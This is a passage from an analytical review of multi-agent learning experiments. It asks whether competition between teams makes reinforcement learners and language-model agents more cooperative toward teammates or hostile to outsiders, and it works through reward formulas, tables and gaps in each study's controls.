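This game is the most informative of the team games because the agents did not start with a purely shared reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can earn 1 over the next few seconds by running at the ball. If it moves into open space instead, it earns nothing for chasing but raises its team's chance of scoring by 10 percentage points. With a weight of 5 on goals, moving into space is worth 0.5, so the agent chases the ball. If selection cuts the weight on chasing to a fifth of its original value, running at the ball is worth 0.2, and the agent moves into space, where its teammate can pass to it. No programmer chose the new weight; it spread because agents that had it won more matches.

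This is close to Darwin's form of group competition, but it avoids the problem he was trying to explain, which is that self-sacrifice leaves a man with fewer children. In the soccer population, a win raises both teammates' ratings, whoever scored. A player that waits for a pass gives up some reward for chasing the ball, but that reward does not affect which agents the program copies. In the earlier formula *w* = 1 − *cx* + *Bp*, the cost *c* is therefore zero, so even a small gain in the chance of winning can spread a cooperative habit. Once the weight on chasing is low, waiting for a pass also reduces the agent's own reward very little, so it is a sacrifice only when measured by the weights the agents started with.

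It is also uncertain how much the changing weights contributed to the passing. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, every version with shaping rewards also had evolving weights, so the results don't show what the agents would have learned with fixed ones. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021) trained agents in the same kind of game with hand-designed rewards. Each player received rewards for approaching the ball and moving it upfield, and both teammates received a large bonus when their team scored.

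Samtani and colleagues divided the training into three stages. An agent learned to score on an empty pitch, a new agent then learned to beat it, and finally two agents learned to play against a pair from the one-against-one stage. These opponents could not coordinate because they had never had a teammate. The new pair still learned to pass, and eventually passed more often than its opponents. It needed fewer than 40 million steps, about a thousandth of what Liu and colleagues used, although its teamwork was less explicit. It also ran at the ball faster as training went on, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents slowed down. These results show that passing can develop without evolving weights and against opponents that do not cooperate with each other.

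### Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and Dota 2

Liu and colleagues adapted their method from *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). Thirty agents played Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Each agent had its own reward weights for 13 kinds of event, and these weights evolved according to match results. The agents came to win more often than strong human players and played well with human teammates. But their rewards gave teammates little reason to compete with each other. Under the game's standard points, a player earns 6 for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate does, and the evolving weights started with a positive value for a teammate's capture. Agents that received only the match result learned nothing,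 so having a rival was not enough by itself. Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but later they mostly stopped and defended their base more. Jaderberg and colleagues credit the agents' performance to the training methods, including the varied population and the evolving rewards.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game in which one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Every hider gets a reward of 1 when all the hiders are hidden and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and every seeker gets the opposite. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then moved the ramps far away and locked them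 in place, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders began locking all the boxes before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues attribute these strategies solely to competition, but their claim is mainly about tool use, and every stage also appeared when each side had only one agent. The evidence of teamwork is that two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than one, and three hiders locked 36 percent more. Because all the hiders had the same reward, this division of labour required no sacrifice.

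In Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, the designers decided how far teammates shared their rewards. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, a system from the AI company OpenAI that beat the world champions in April 2019. A setting called team spirit, τ, combines the reward ρᵢ that each character earns with the team's average ρ̄:

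*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Berner and colleagues raised τ, the "team spirit" weight on the team's average reward, from 0.3 to 1 during training, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in a later run that reached the same level of skill. Suppose a character can give up 5 so that a teammate gains 10. The average for the five characters rises by 1, so the character's own reward changes by −5(1 − τ) + τ, which is −3.2 when τ is 0.3, −0.2 when it is 0.8 and +1 when it is 1. In this example, helping becomes worthwhile because the researchers raised τ, whatever the opponents do. The researchers lacked the resources to test most changes of this kind separately, so the results don't show how much team spirit contributed to teamwork. Copies of a single neural network controlled all five characters, so any sacrifice benefited another copy of the same network.

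### Competition as a source of harder practice

Shared reward removes the social dilemma, so teammates in these games mostly have to learn coordination. Opponents can help them learn it by being hard to beat. Baker and colleagues describe training against copies of oneself as a natural curriculum, because the opponents are always at an appropriate level. In hide-and-seek, each new strategy gave the other side a new problem to solve. Jaderberg and colleagues matched agents of similar skill so that the result of each game would be uncertain. If one side always won, playing slightly better would rarely change the result, and the agents would learn little.

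Agents without teammates also benefit from this kind of practice. In the one-against-one stage of Samtani and colleagues' training, a lone player learned to feint and to win the ball back. If competition improves lone players too, a team's improvement under competition is not a sign that teammates have become more committed to each other. Passing may be just another skill that becomes useful against good opponents, because one player often struggles to dribble past two defenders.

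Jordan and colleagues found that people contributed as much to reach a random target as to beat a rival group. The target gave people a reason to contribute, but an opponent in a team game also gives agents experience they can learn from. A designer could provide equally useful experience by making the task harder as the agents improve.

### The missing no-rival control

Jaderberg and colleagues ran the closest thing to a control without rivals. They tested pairs of identical agents on a version of Capture the Flag with no opponents, in which the pair collects as many flags as it can. Agents trained in ordinary matches scored 37 flags per game on average, compared with 14 for the scripted players that come with the game. But agents trained only on the version without opponents scored 44. A simpler kind of agent also scored more after training without opponents (30) than after training in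 matches (23).

The comparison isn't a strict control, because the agents trained without opponents had practised the exact task in the test and had a different reward. It does show that pairs can learn to do well together at this task without facing opponents. These agents would probably not do well in a real match, where opponents steal flags and attack.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. When the reward was based on everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less than agents trained with opponents. This difference can't be attributed to the opponents alone, because the reward changed too.

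A control for the soccer experiment would need defenders, because passing is useful mainly when somebody is in the way. It could use scripted defenders that become steadily harder to beat, and copy agents according to how quickly their pairs score. If the reward weight on chasing the ball still fell and long passes still became common, a shared result and harder practice would be enough to explain Liu and colleagues' findings. Another run could keep the rival team but fix the reward weights, to test whether facing opponents makes agents play more cooperatively when selection can't change what they are rewarded for.

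### Why play against opponents reveals no attitude

These games also can't show whether competition makes agents disregard or dislike outsiders. In hide-and-seek, every player on one side receives some reward *R* and every opponent receives −*R*, which makes the game zero-sum. The earlier formula *u* = *x* + α*x*ᵢ + γ*x*ₒ then becomes

*u* = *R* + α*R* − γ*R* = (1 + α − γ)*R*

As long as 1 + α − γ is positive, the player does best by making *R* as large as possible. A selfish player (α = 0, γ = 0), a loyal player who hates the opponents (α = 1, γ = −1) and a player who wishes the opponents well (α = 0, γ = 0.5) therefore all play the same way. A player would play differently only if it cared more about the opponents than about itself and its teammates combined.

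In one of Baker and colleagues' variants, the seekers earned rewards by collecting food, and the hiders received the negative of the seekers' reward. While the seekers were still unable to move, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third brought a box to help wall them in. Trapping the seekers was an efficient strategy because it kept them from collecting food, though the same behavior would look cruel among people.

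The other systems also had opposition built into their rewards. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. Jaderberg and colleagues started every agent with a negative weight on opponents' captures. Evolution could change a weight only by raising or lowering it by 20 percent at a time, which cannot make a negative weight positive, so their agents could not have evolved a reward for opponents' success.

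The agents also had no lasting out-group. Liu et al. and Jaderberg et al. kept reassigning agents to teams. In hide-and-seek, one network controlled both hiders and seekers in all the main experiments, while OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. To find out whether training had created an attitude to outsiders, researchers would have to let the agents help a former opponent without harming their own team, as Weisel and Böhm did with football fans.

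## Reinforcement learners in social dilemmas, with and without rival teams

Teammates in the soccer and hide-and-seek experiments gave up little or nothing by helping each other. Other researchers have trained teams in social dilemmas, where an agent gives something up by cooperating. So far they have learned a good deal about teams without rivals, but much less about teams with rivals.

### Teams that share rewards but do not compete

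In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, David Radke, Kate Larson and Tim Brecht trained 30 agents to play the prisoner's dilemma. They divided the agents into equal teams, ranging from one team of 30 to 30 teams of one. In each round, every agent played with a partner who was equally likely to come from any team. An agent saw its partner's team number, but not which member it was facing or what that member chose. It could cooperate, which lowered its own payoff by *c* and raised its partner's by *b*, or defect. Teammates pooled their payoffs and each received the average. No team's reward depended on how it ranked against the others.

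Radke, Larson and Brecht worked out when cooperation would pay for an agent that doesn't know its partner's team. Let ν be the chance that the partner is a teammate. Two teammates split whatever they earn together, so if only one of them cooperates, the pair earns *b* − *c* and each gets half of that. If both cooperate, each gets *b* − *c*, and if neither does, each gets nothing. Cooperating with a teammate therefore raises an agent's reward by (*b* − *c*)/2, whatever the teammate does. Cooperating with an outsider costs *c*, whatever the outsider does. On average, cooperation pays if

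ν(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)*c*

Multiplying by 2 and collecting the terms in ν gives ν(*b* + *c*) ≥ 2*c*, or

ν ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*)

In the experiments, *c* was always 1. With five teams of six, ν is 0.2, so the condition holds only when *b* is 10. The table compares this condition with what the agents learned. It also shows how much one act of cooperation changes the average payoff of a six-member team, which is what each agent is trained on.

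| Benefit *b* | ν needed | Change in team average from helping a teammate | Change from helping an outsider | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | −0.17 | Cooperate with teammates, defect on outsiders |
| 5 | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.17 | Cooperate with both |
| 10 | 0.18 | +1.50 | −0.17 | Cooperate with both |

The agents began cooperating with teammates almost immediately. When *b* was 5 or 10, every arrangement with at least two agents per team earned about as much as a single team of 30. Agents without teammates always earned less than agents in teams.

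The condition slightly exaggerates the temptation to defect because it halves the gain from helping a teammate but counts the full cost of helping an outsider. In the experiment, each agent's reward was its team's average, which divides both amounts by six. Cooperating then does at least as well as defecting if ν(*b* − *c*) ≥ (1 − ν)*c*, or ν ≥ *c*/*b*. That threshold is 0.5 when *b* is 2 and exactly 0.2 when *b* is 5. At *b* = 5, an agent that couldn't tell teammates from outsiders would therefore have lost nothing by cooperating with everyone.

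But these agents could tell teammates from outsiders. When the partner is an outsider, cooperating lowers the team's average by a sixth of *c*, however large *b* is, so defecting is always better in a single round. The partner also can't reciprocate, because it never learns what the agent did. For that reason, Radke, Larson and Brecht's comparison of the agents' behaviour with direct reciprocity between human groups seems loose.

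In a later paper, they suggested that pooled payoffs make the agents' rewards less variable and that meetings with teammates give a strong signal in favour of cooperation. The amounts in the table fit this explanation. When *b* is 2, the signal from helping a teammate is as strong as the opposite signal from helping an outsider, and when *b* is 5, it is four times as strong. A single neural network handles both kinds of partner, so learning to cooperate with teammates may also make an agent more likely to cooperate with outsiders. If so, the agents' cooperation with outsiders is a learning error, although it lasted for the whole million rounds of training.

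At *b* = 2, in-group cooperation and defection against outsiders appeared together without any contest between teams, as the reward alone would predict.

### Cleaning the river

Cleanup, described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), is a video game on a small grid that resembles a public goods game. Players earn 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. As waste builds up in a nearby river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Players can leave the orchard to clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing, so each would rather have someone else do it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) confirmed the dilemma in tests with people. Within a group, people who contributed more earned less, but groups that contributed more earned more.

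Radke, Larson and Brecht trained groups of six agents, with eight runs for each arrangement. Agents with separate rewards hardly cleaned, and in one typical run five of them relied on a single cleaner. A single team of six did much better. Two teams of three and three teams of two did better still, even though each team had an incentive to leave the cleaning to the others.

The small teams did better because they divided the work better. Between them, they tended to have two cleaners and four apple pickers, while the team of six usually had four cleaners and only two pickers. With three teams of two, one pair typically picked apples and left the cleaning to the other two pairs, so rewards were less equal than with two teams of three.

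In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), Radke, Larson and colleagues studied why small teams do better by varying the size of a single team. Having a teammate in the orchard helps an agent learn to clean, because while the agent cleans, it receives a share of each apple the teammate picks. A lone agent gets nothing while it cleans and may never discover that cleaning leads to apples. In a simple test game with the same structure, a lone agent earned 25 percent of the best possible reward, and a team of two earned 67 percent.

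Credit assignment is harder in a large team because the average reward hardly changes with what one member does. Radke and colleagues proved that the information an agent gets from the team reward approaches zero as the team grows. Teams of two and four did best in Cleanup. A team of six had three cleaners, two of whom tended to clean the same stretch of river. Since the team of six had no conflict of interest, the smaller teams' advantage came from better coordination rather than greater self-sacrifice.

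### Mixing self-interest with the team's interest

Teammates in these experiments shared everything. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht let each agent's reward combine its own payoff, its team's average and the average of the whole population:

*R* = ψ × (own payoff) + φ × (team average) + ω × (population average)

The three weights add up to 1, and the researchers call them the agent's credo. Their prisoner's dilemma experiment used 25 agents in five teams, with *b* set to 5. Agents that cared only about their own payoff defected on everyone, and agents that cared only about the population cooperated with everyone. When *c* was 1 and a partner was equally likely to come from any team, agents that cared only about their team cooperated with teammates, and nearly all of them also cooperated with outsiders.

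Radke, Larson and Brecht then varied the cost of cooperating and the chance of meeting a teammate. By their calculation, purely team-focused agents had a reason to defect in eight of the nine settings, but the agents learned to cooperate in five. At the lowest cost, agents still cooperated even when their own payoff had a weight of 0.2. They did not cooperate when they were mostly selfish.

In Cleanup, the researchers tried 21 combinations of weights with six agents in three teams of two. The table shows four of them.

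| Weight on self, team, population | Average reward per agent | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230 | Four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 306 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 250 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299 | Two cleaners, four pickers |

A little selfishness helped agents that cared about the whole population, because it gave two of the cleaners a reason to pick apples. More selfishness hurt the teams, because some agents that should have been cleaning pursued apples instead.

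The two best mixtures in the table give outsiders very different weights. With weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on a team of two, an agent's own payoff counts for 0.6, its teammate's for 0.4, and an outsider's for nothing. In the formula *u* = *x* + α*x*ᵢ + γ*x*ₒ, α is then 0.67 and γ is 0, which is out-group disregard. With weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the population, α and γ are both 0.4, so an outsider's payoff counts as much as a teammate's. Both mixtures led to the same division of labour and similar rewards, so a high score for the whole group doesn't show whether its members care about outsiders.

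*Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) let agents adjust their own weights, which the researchers had set in those earlier experiments. Each agent had a second learner that could move the weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 games, based on the reward the agent had just earned. All the agents started with all their weight on the population. By the end of training, they earned an average of 320, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed at the starting values. Agents with a fixed weight of 1 on their team did better than both. In one run, an agent that had been cleaning began to put more weight on itself and its team, and later switched to picking apples, which gave the group a better division of labour. The experiment had only four runs per condition, but it shows that agents can change how much weight they give their teammates without a rival team.

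### Other ways to get cooperation without a rival

Learning agents can also cooperate without shared rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners. Because their opponents varied, they had to work out during each game what kind of partner they had and adapt to it. Adaptable agents are open to extortion, because a partner can make them give more by threatening to defect. When two extorters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained against only one other learner learned to defect on each other.

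*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes an agent that switches between a cooperative and a defecting way of playing. Ordinary learners, which had failed to cooperate with copies of themselves, learned to cooperate with this agent. The agent had no access to the other player's reward and didn't communicate with the other player.

Designers can also put loyalty directly into the reward. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments, includes teams whose members can free-ride. Without a loyalty term, a member contributes only until the reward it gives up by adding a little more effort equals its share of the team's resulting gain. A loyalty term raises contributions above that level.

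Favouritism can also appear without rivalry. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) simulates agents that learn how likely others are to cooperate. If they keep a separate record for each individual, they cooperate about 84 percent of the time and treat the two groups alike. If they lump outsiders together, one outsider's defection damages the reputation of its whole group, and agents retaliate against members who did not defect. Cooperation with outsiders then breaks down more often than cooperation within the group. With more groups, each contains fewer of an agent's neighbours, so the retaliation spreads less and favouritism shrinks.

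A rival team gives agents new opponents to learn from and may give them a reason to treat all outsiders alike. If an experiment simply adds a rival, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of varied partners or of the agents' poor record-keeping for an effect of competition.

### Selection among groups

One way to make groups compete is to let successful groups' habits spread, as in evolutionary models of multi-level selection. Wang and colleagues did this with agents that also learned during their lives. They used Cleanup and a second game, Harvest, in which apples grow back only if other apples are nearby. If players in Harvest pick apples as fast as they can, the apples soon run out and everyone ends up with less.

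Each agent had a policy network that chose its moves and a tiny reward network that gave it an extra reward based on how well each of the five players had recently done. The agent learned from this extra reward and the apples it collected. Selection determined whether a reward network rewarded or penalized an agent for the other players' success.

For each game, the program drew five policy networks at random from a population of 50. In the main version, it gave all five the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. A policy network's success depended on its own player's score, and a reward network's on the combined score of all five players. As in the soccer training, the program replaced weaker networks of each kind with altered copies of stronger ones. Each group of five lasted for one game and never played another group, so the groups competed only over which reward network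 spread.

Wang and colleagues compared this with versions that had no reward networks or gave each player its own. They also compared random matching with assortative matching, which grouped players who had recently behaved cooperatively, for example by cleaning the river.

| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Almost no reward in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | No better |
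| One per player | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per player | Assortative | Very high in both |
| One shared by the group | Random | About as high as with assortative matching |

The best versions did as well as agents with a dislike of inequality that earlier researchers had designed by hand and tuned for these games. In Cleanup, the shared reward network simply made other players' success rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated mixture, perhaps to keep anyone from taking too many apples.

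The earlier condition *FB* > *c* means that selection among groups works well only if groups differ a great deal. Since all five players share a reward network, all the variation in reward networks lies between groups, so *F* is 1, far higher than in Efferson and colleagues' simulations. A generous reward network therefore never competes with a selfish one in the same game. Selfishness can still spread through the policy networks, because the program copies those according to individual scores, but this did not undo the cooperation during training.

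Selection on the group's total may not have been essential. When five players share a reward network, the average player's score is a fifth of the group's total, so selecting networks by the score of one randomly chosen player would favour the same networks on average, with more noise. Giving groupmates the same motives seems to be the important step. Assortative matching supports this, because it also produced cooperation by grouping similar players, even though selection acted only on individuals. Bilancini and colleagues' model of parochialism relies on a similar effect.

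The soccer agents' reward weights evolved according to match results, whereas no group in Wang and colleagues' experiment could hinder another. The experiment shows that group-level selection can make learners give up apples to clean a river, but not what competing directly against a rival group would add. It also does not show how agents treat outsiders, because all the players in each game belonged to the same group.

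In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues (2018) used population growth as another form of selection. Subpopulations grew when their members earned more, as Thomas Malthus thought human populations did when incomes rose. The researchers found that this helped agents benefit more from specialisation and division of labour than training against copies of themselves did.

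### A rival team in a communication task

*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a controlled test of rivalry. In its task, two agents have to develop a language. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. The other must name two of these properties, and only it knows which two. The agents exchange messages from vocabularies of three and four symbols. Both receive a reward *R* if the answer is right and lose 10*R* if it is wrong, so neither has an incentive to free-ride.

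Liang and colleagues trained two such teams side by side and linked them in up to three ways. With a relative reward, a team that answered wrongly lost 100*R* instead of 10*R* if the other team was right. With overhearing, each team received the other's messages during half of the training. With task sharing, each team also saw the other's object and question. When they tested a team, they replaced all information from the other team with zeros, so the team had to rely on what it had learned.

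They called all three links sources of competition, but only the relative reward makes one team's result depend on the other team's. The other two only provide information.

The experiment had four controls without any link between teams. A single team named the properties of new objects correctly 46 percent of the time. A single team that lost 100*R* for every mistake scored 50 percent, and one with a larger network scored 53 percent. The last control trained two teams separately and kept the better one, which scored 58 percent. This control was needed because one of two teams is likely to do well by luck. The table compares it with the linked teams, where the winner is the first team to get every training example right. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

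| Link between the teams | Winner or better team (%) | Other team (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 38 | 48 |
| Task sharing | 53 | 42 | 47 |
| Overhearing | 66 | 23 | 44 |
| Overhearing and task sharing | 76 | 41 | 58 |
| Relative reward | 69 | 44 | 56 |
| Relative reward and task sharing | 69 | 27 | 48 |
| Relative reward and overhearing | 78 | 28 | 53 |
| All three | 77 | 29 | 53 |

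Liang and colleagues concluded that competition improves performance and speeds up learning, and the winners' scores support this. But the two teams' average score improved much less, and in some conditions not at all. The links between the teams mostly widened the gap between winners and losers. Liang and colleagues describe the losing team as helping the winner to its own detriment. Part of the gap probably arose because training stopped for both teams as soon as one had mastered the training examples.

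The relative reward on its own raised the winners' score from 58 to 69 percent, but scores varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 29 and 19 points) that chance could easily explain the difference. Overhearing and task sharing together raised the score to 76 percent without any relative reward, close to the best result. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing another team at work, and a friendly team could provide that as well.

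Winning teams also developed more useful messages. In the condition with all three links, the second agent's answers depended more on what its partner had said than in any of the controls. This is better coordination, because with a shared reward neither agent had to give anything up to help its teammate. The relative reward gave a team a reason to want its rival to fail, but only when its own answer was wrong, and Liang and colleagues didn't test whether teams tried to mislead each other.

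### Competition between teammates

Competition inside a team can help too. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, added competition between teammates to games in which they all share a goal, including simulated football and battles in the video game StarCraft. A central module ranks the teammates at every step and gives each a different extra reward. Training adjusts the module so that the extra rewards increase the team's real score.

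Agents with a single shared reward tend to behave alike and explore too little, a problem Mai and colleagues tried to solve with ranked rewards. These gave the agents different incentives, so they took on different roles, and the method outperformed several established ones. Some conflict between teammates made the team more effective, much as a little self-interest produced a better division of labour in Cleanup.

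### The same learners with and without a rival

Searches of the preprint literature, where most of this work first appears, turn up no study that trained the same reinforcement learners in the same costly dilemma with and without a rival team, though one may exist elsewhere. Liang and colleagues included a rival team and good controls, but their task was not a social dilemma. Wang and colleagues studied a dilemma with selection among groups, but no rival team took part in the game. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020), which discussed competition between groups among other forces, noted that the influence of group size and structure on agents that train together still "requires investigation".

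*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) compares individual agents with and without competition. The same kind of learner played three versions of an open-world game. In the basic version, each agent earned its own reward. In the second, agents could attack each other, and in the third, they shared rewards. Agents achieved less in the second and third versions than in the basic one. When they could attack each other, they also stayed further apart, which may have made it harder to learn from one another. Since the agents were not in teams, the results don't show how an outside threat would affect teammates.

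Cleanup would be a good environment for the missing experiment. A second group with its own river and orchard could compete with the first through transfers, as in the token game. The transfers would be large enough for a selfish learner to gain by cleaning.

In the control condition, a group would play for the same payments against a recording of another group's scores. An agent that learns only from its own reward has the same incentive to clean in both conditions. If groups with live rivals cleaned more, the cause would have to be something a recording lacks, such as opponents that adjust to what the group does. After training, the researchers could end the contest and let agents clean or pollute the other group's river at a small cost to themselves, to see whether any hostility continues without the incentive for it.

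## Language-model agents under team rivalry

A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour by adjusting the numerical weights in its neural network. The language-model agents described below use an already trained model whose weights stay fixed during play. Before each decision, a program sends the model a text with the rules, the agent's goal and a record of earlier events, and the model replies with a move. The agent adapts only because this text changes, so if the program deleted the record, the agent would go back to playing as it did at the start.

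A rival team can affect language-model agents only through what their text contains and how the model responds to it. The text may show that teammates return favours and rivals don't, and an agent that responds to this is doing something close to learning. But one sentence about helping the group in the experimenter's instructions may be enough to produce loyalty. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about wars, tribes and sports teams, so the mere mention of two groups may lead them to imitate what people do in such situations.

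Competition can also change which agents people use. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who see how well other people's agents do and copy the successful ones. In groups of 64, selfish agents took over in all three games, and everyone did poorly. In groups of four, selection among groups kept more cooperative agents in a public goods game and in a game about a shared resource, but not in the third game. Selection among groups depends on differences between them, and small groups differ more by chance. Because this process changes only the mix of agents in use, the results don't show how an agent responds to a rival it is facing.

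### A tournament between two teams

Tonini and Galke used tournaments to test Efferson and colleagues' theory that repeated play and group competition together support cooperation that neither supports alone. In each tournament, six copies of the same model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other 0. The prompt called the choices "action a" and "action b" to keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" from influencing the model.

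Either player could end a match after any round and move on to a new partner. Each player had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, too few to play every match to its full length. Every five rounds, the model wrote, criticised and revised a plan, which carried over from one match to the next. In the first round of a match, the prompt described the partner only as an unknown player from an unknown group, so first moves show how an agent treats a partner it can't identify.

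Tonini and Galke ran three versions of the tournament. In the repeated-play version, there were no teams, and every player met every other, which made 15 matches. The prompt told each player to aim for the highest personal score. In the group-competition version, there were two teams of three, and players met only members of the other team, which made nine matches. Their goal was the highest group score. The combined version had the same teams, but players also met their teammates, and the prompt asked for the highest group and personal scores.

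They ran each version five times with each of three small open models, Qwen3, Phi4 and Cogito. The table gives the average share of cooperative moves.

| Model and moves counted | Repeated play | Group competition | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all rounds | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3, first rounds | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Phi4, all rounds | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Phi4, first rounds | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
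| Cogito, all rounds | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Cogito, first rounds | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined version, as the theory predicts, and Phi4 cooperated about twice as often there as in repeated play. Cogito cooperated most when it met only members of the other team, which the theory doesn't predict. After every match, Tonini and Galke questioned the models about the rules and the state of the game. Cogito gave the worst answers, and the researchers suggest that it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically.

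In the combined version, all three models cooperated more with teammates than with members of the other team. This gap, which the paper shows only in a chart, was largest for Phi4 and smallest for Cogito. Tonini and Galke conclude that most of the extra cooperation took place within teams, and that an external enemy pressured teammates to cooperate.

The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the evidence. Phi4's 95 percent interval in the combined version runs only from 0.40 to 0.46, but it is based on a running average, so successive values share most of their moves. The first-round intervals are wider, and Qwen3's interval in the combined version (0.31 to 0.47) overlaps with its interval in repeated play (0.20 to 0.34).

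### Where the extra cooperation could come from

Tonini and Galke's group-competition version had no matches between teammates, so their figures of 0.13 for Phi4 and 0.23 for Qwen3 measure only how these agents treated outsiders. They can't show whether a rival alone makes teammates cooperate. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, individuals under group competition still played one game with a member of their own group.

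The missing matches also distort the comparison with the combined version, where six of the 15 matches were between teammates and nine were between teams. If all matches lasted equally long and Phi4 cooperated with outsiders 13 percent of the time in both versions, its overall rate of 43 percent in the combined version would require it to cooperate with teammates about 88 percent of the time. For Qwen3, the same calculation gives about 46 percent. These figures are rough because players could leave matches early, but they show that including matches between teammates could by itself raise the overall rate.

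The stated goal also changed between versions. Two teammates who play each other earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating with a teammate therefore always raises the team's total, by 1 point if the teammate cooperates and by 3 if the teammate defects. Against a member of the other team, cooperating in a single round lowers the total by 2 points if the opponent cooperates and by 1 if the opponent defects. Telling an agent to raise its group's score is therefore enough to make it favour teammates, much as a shared reward led some of the reinforcement learners in the previous section to defect on non-teammates.

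Repeated play without teams isn't a neutral baseline either, because its prompt told each of the six players "to have the highest personal score", which sets them all against one another. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and makes a competitor lose 3. This contest between individuals may partly explain the low cooperation rates of Qwen3 and Phi4 in this version. The combined version softened the contest by adding a shared goal.

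The first-round results have a similar problem. Tonini and Galke read the higher rates in the combined version as greater willingness to cooperate with strangers. But each player there has two teammates and three opponents, so an unknown partner is a teammate two times in five. For a player who counts only the team's points in that first round, cooperating gains an average of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points if the partner defects and loses 0.8 if the partner cooperates. Cooperating therefore raises the team's average score as long as unknown partners cooperate less than about 43 percent of the time. Qwen3 cooperated in 39 percent of first rounds and Phi4 in 43 percent. Models of this size probably didn't do this calculation, and later rounds matter too, but players who count the team's points would have a reason to cooperate at about these rates without any particular attitude toward strangers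 or rivals.

A smaller problem is that Tonini and Galke give two sets of payoffs. The table in their paper, which their project page repeats, gives 0 points each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The prompt that they quote gives 1 and 0, and so does their sample record of a match for the case it shows. Both sets make the game a prisoner's dilemma, but they differ in how well repeated play can support cooperation. Take a partner who plays the unforgiving strategy Grim, and let δ be the chance of another round. Defecting gains 2 points at once and then loses 3 − *P* in every later round, where *P* is the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperating therefore pays if

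δ ≥ 2/(5 − *P*)

δ must be at least 0.5 with the prompt's payoffs and at least 0.4 with the table's. The agents probably played the harder version, with the prompt's payoffs. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to repeat the three tournaments, but it doesn't explain the differences between them, since they presumably shared the same payoffs.

The tournament shows that small language models treat teammates better than rivals after reading instructions that favour the team, but not that the presence of a rival causes this. A better control would remove the other team but keep the teammates, their matches and a goal about the group's total. If Phi4 still cooperated with teammates about as often, the instruction would explain the result, just as a target with a prize explained the higher contributions in Jordan and colleagues' experiments with people.

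Other studies of competition between language-model agents have mixed results. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates agents that have to survive, sets Tonini and Galke's finding beside a study by Ma and colleagues in which debating agents competed to survive. That pressure made them compete too much and do worse at the task. By contrast, in Dai and colleagues' simulated society, scarce resources and the need to survive led to more cooperative arrangements. Whether pressure helps seems to depend on what the environment rewards, since a debater can win without being right.

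### Favouring one's own group without a contest

Of the main studies in this section, only Tonini and Galke's had teams that competed. Several others measure how agents treat outsiders without competition between groups, which helps to show how much favouritism already exists before a rival is added.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a log of what it and others had given. Chen then asked each agent to make several one-off decisions under different conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the in-group member minus the points given to the outsider.

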